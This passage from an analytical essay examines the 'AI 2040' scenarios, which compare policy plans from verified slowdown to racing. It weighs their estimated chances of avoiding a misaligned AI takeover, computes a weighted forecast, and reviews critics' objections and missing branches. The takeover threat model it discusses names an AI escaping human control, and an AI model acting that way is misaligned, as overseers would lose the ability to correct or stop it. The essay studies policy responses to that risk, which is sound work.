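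|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: indefinite halt | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | part of "other" |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The ranking partly reflects how much safety work each plan allows. He expects about a million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A and 200 under Plan D. The gap in compute is larger, with 100 billion H100-equivalent-years under Plan A and 500,000 under Plan D.

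Avoiding a takeover also falls well short of success. Even under Plan A, 30 of the 72 points go to futures in which AI doesn't take over but the outcome is less than great.

Sources give two different ranges for the odds of Plan A. The supplement gives 3–15 percent, which Friedman also quotes. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's late July interview with 80,000 Hours, give 5–20 percent for "Plan A (or something like it)". They don't explain the difference, but the likely reasons are that "something like it" covers more futures than the supplement's Plan A and that some of the authors had become more hopeful. Lawfare's host reported in early August that Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent after the Hugging Face hack. It seems best to use 3–15 percent for Plan A as the supplement defines it, and to treat 5–20 percent as a later estimate of something broader.

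Kokotajlo also cut his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 percent. He moved only three of those ten points to Plan A, so he must have given the remaining seven to different plans or to "other". When the supplement came out, all five thought Plan D was the most likely path.

### What "other" does to a forecast

A forecaster can combine the two kinds of estimate to calculate an overall chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover. The weights below are illustrative but close to the middle of the authors' ranges.

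| Plan | Weight | Chance of avoiding takeover | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 72% | 5.76 |
| B | 12% | 50% | 6.00 |
| C+ | 17% | 45% | 7.65 |
| C | 15% | 40% | 6.00 |
| D | 35% | 25% | 8.75 |
| Other | 13% | unknown | 0 to 13 |

The named plans contribute about 34 points. If every future in "other" ended in a takeover, the total would stay at 34 percent. If none did, it would be 47 percent. A forecaster who ignored "other" and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 100 would get 39 percent, but would be assuming that the undescribed futures are about as safe as the average described one.

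Plan D is the most dangerous plan, but it contributes the most to the total chance of avoiding takeover because it is so much likelier than the others. With these weights, a world that avoided takeover along one of the named paths would be more likely to have raced than to have followed Plan A, the one success that *AI 2040* describes at length. Plan A accounts for only about a sixth of those successes. This doesn't make racing a good idea, because moving ten points of weight from Plan D to Plan A would raise the total by 4.7 points.

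Disagreement about the named plans matters at least as much as the unknown futures grouped under "other". Under somewhat looser assumptions, the authors' own estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover in Plan D ranged from 10 percent (Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Greenblatt). Plan D has a weight of 35 percent, so that gap alone moves the total by nearly 16 points, compared with 13 for "other". Writing out more branches can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how hard AI is to control.

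The multiplication also doesn't account for why governments would choose a plan. Lifland estimated what would happen if the US tried each one, but governments are most likely to agree on something like Plan A after alarming incidents. In a world with many such incidents, AI may be harder to control than he assumed. If so, Plan A would succeed less than 72 percent of the time in the worlds where anyone tried it.

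### Scenario scrutiny

*AI 2040* presents a policy as a story because writing a plan out in detail is meant to expose its flaws, a method called scenario scrutiny. Someone who proposes inspections of data centres, for instance, has to say when the inspectors arrive, why each government lets them in, and what a government that wanted to cheat would have done beforehand. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI fail this test. He thinks people with no plan should likewise have to describe what muddling through would look like.

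Writing ideas out seems to have helped with Plan A. The AI Futures Project says in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that its staff often wrote up an idea they liked and then found it was inconsistent with another part of the plan.

A plan can be consistent and still be wrong. In *AI 2040*, almost nothing important happens until the US and China make their deal, although Kokotajlo now wishes the story had the US regulate its own companies first. The story forks only once, in 2029, and leaves out a path from Plan C+ to Plan A, even though that may be the most likely way to reach Plan A. A year of scenario scrutiny before publication didn't fix that.

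Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, made a broader objection soon after the launch. According to Hamamoto, Krier argued that presenting a policy as a story locks in its assumptions and gives it more coherence than is justified. Krier doubts, for example, that the economy will grow by 50 percent in 2032. He thinks *AI 2040* moves far too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal and in use almost everywhere. The citizen's dividend and the limits on robot production follow quite naturally from that step, so readers can check that these parts fit together without learning whether the step was realistic.

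The AI Futures Project wishes it had separated its predictions more clearly from its recommendations, and calls the problem "an inherent difficulty of the format". It still thinks scenarios are better than every other way of recommending AI policy, because most policy papers let their authors avoid making any real claims about the future. It also says Plan A locks in very little, because ten extra years would give companies and regulators more room for trial and error than a race would.

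One reader replied that Plan A does commit governments to some strong policies from the start, and that preventing progress is an odd way to encourage experiments. That is fair, since regulators could revise safety standards every year under Plan A but couldn't easily undo a global chip register or un-publish a decade of research. The AI Futures Project later decided that its reply had been too combative, softened it, and removed two of the passages it had accused Krier of getting wrong.

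In the discussion below the reply, one of Plan A's authors suggested that Krier doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and that almost all their other disagreements follow from this. Other readers pointed out that someone can expect superhuman AI and still doubt that it would transform the economy so fast. Either way, the dispute is about an assumption shared by all the plans in *AI 2040*, which differ in what governments and companies do but all have AI soon becoming superintelligent if nobody intervenes. Krier's objection is therefore strong against *AI 2040* as a picture of the future, but weaker against scenarios in general, because a writer can vary the disputed assumption from one scenario to another, as the Centre for Future Generations did.

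Friedman objects that a stress test can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. The authors could answer that they assume only that Washington adopts Plan A, and predict everything afterwards. A president can reasonably be told what would happen if the government did something, even if it probably won't. But this answer doesn't cover China's agreement, which the plan needs just as much. The authors also estimate, in a figure Friedman quotes, that the deal would have about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If Plan A has a 3–15 percent chance of happening, the chance that it happens and stays intact for a decade is roughly 2–8 percent.

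Kokotajlo would like others to go further and test plans in war games, where somebody is assigned to break them. He told Lawfare about a game that Japanese officers played to prepare for the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans placed a fleet to the north and destroyed the Japanese force. This was a possibility the plan had left out, but the planners dismissed it because they thought the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they won the battle.

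Publishing a scenario may also affect which future happens. Richard Ngo, another critic, argues that the AI Futures Project inadvertently strengthens the idea of a race with China by writing about it so much. Kokotajlo says policymakers in Washington already think in those terms and he wanted to start from their view, but he admits that Ngo may be right.

### Branches that readers found missing

One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post asked why no plan has the US government take over the AI companies. By 2028 in the story, AI is the biggest issue in the election and many voters dislike the companies, so candidates would compete to offer the simplest and most dramatic solution. The reader cited the Defense Production Act, earlier nationalisations and Prohibition, and doubted that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to make a deal with China would leave it in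 private hands.

Plan B includes a form of nationalisation, since it merges the leading companies into one project under the president, but it combines this with sabotage of China. No plan covers a government taking over the companies in order to slow down or halt. Some critics say that Plan A amounts to nationalisation. The AI Futures Project disagrees, because private companies would still compete and greater transparency would make it harder for officials to bully them. Barnett and Scher's tree has a branch for a national project, which is a good reason to read more than one set of scenarios.

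Even a rough guess about a missing branch makes the forecast more precise. Suppose that nationalisation without sabotage makes up 5 of the 13 points in "other" and is as safe as Plan B, and that Plan S makes up another 4 and is as safe as Plan A. Together they add about 5 points to the total and leave only 4 points unknown, which narrows the range from 34–47 percent to about 40–44 percent. These guesses could easily be wrong, but readers can criticise them, which they can't do with a single figure for "other".

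Stalled progress is harder to fit into a list of policies, because AI could level off during a race, a slowdown or a sabotage campaign. Adding another lettered plan wouldn't help. Accounting for a stall would require a second variable, such as the Centre for Future Generations' distinction between fast and gradual progress, and an estimate of how each plan performs in both cases.

Plan A would probably do worse than racing if AI progress stalled by itself well short of superintelligence. Publishing all research would remove much of the reward for inventing better algorithms. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because it wants algorithms to improve slowly, but if superintelligence were not coming, slower improvement would mostly delay useful products. Supporters can reply that an unnecessary slowdown does much less harm than an unsafe race. How much that matters depends on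 how likely a stall is, and *AI 2040* gives no probability for one.

Superintelligence may also arrive too early for these plans. All of them begin in 2029, after a presidential election about AI. In the scenario, AI fully automates AI research in 2030 if nobody intervenes. That year was Larsen's median forecast when the project began, and the team chose a different date from the one in *AI 2027* so that its scenarios would cover a range of years. Kokotajlo expected automation sooner. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. If that forecast is right, the decision will fall to the current president and the Congress that takes office in January, and *AI 2040* has no branch for either. Larsen has invited other people to write scenarios for proposals that his team didn't cover. The project's own recent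 work consists of shorter proposals that could start immediately, such as an 18 November plan to pace AI by reallocating compute.
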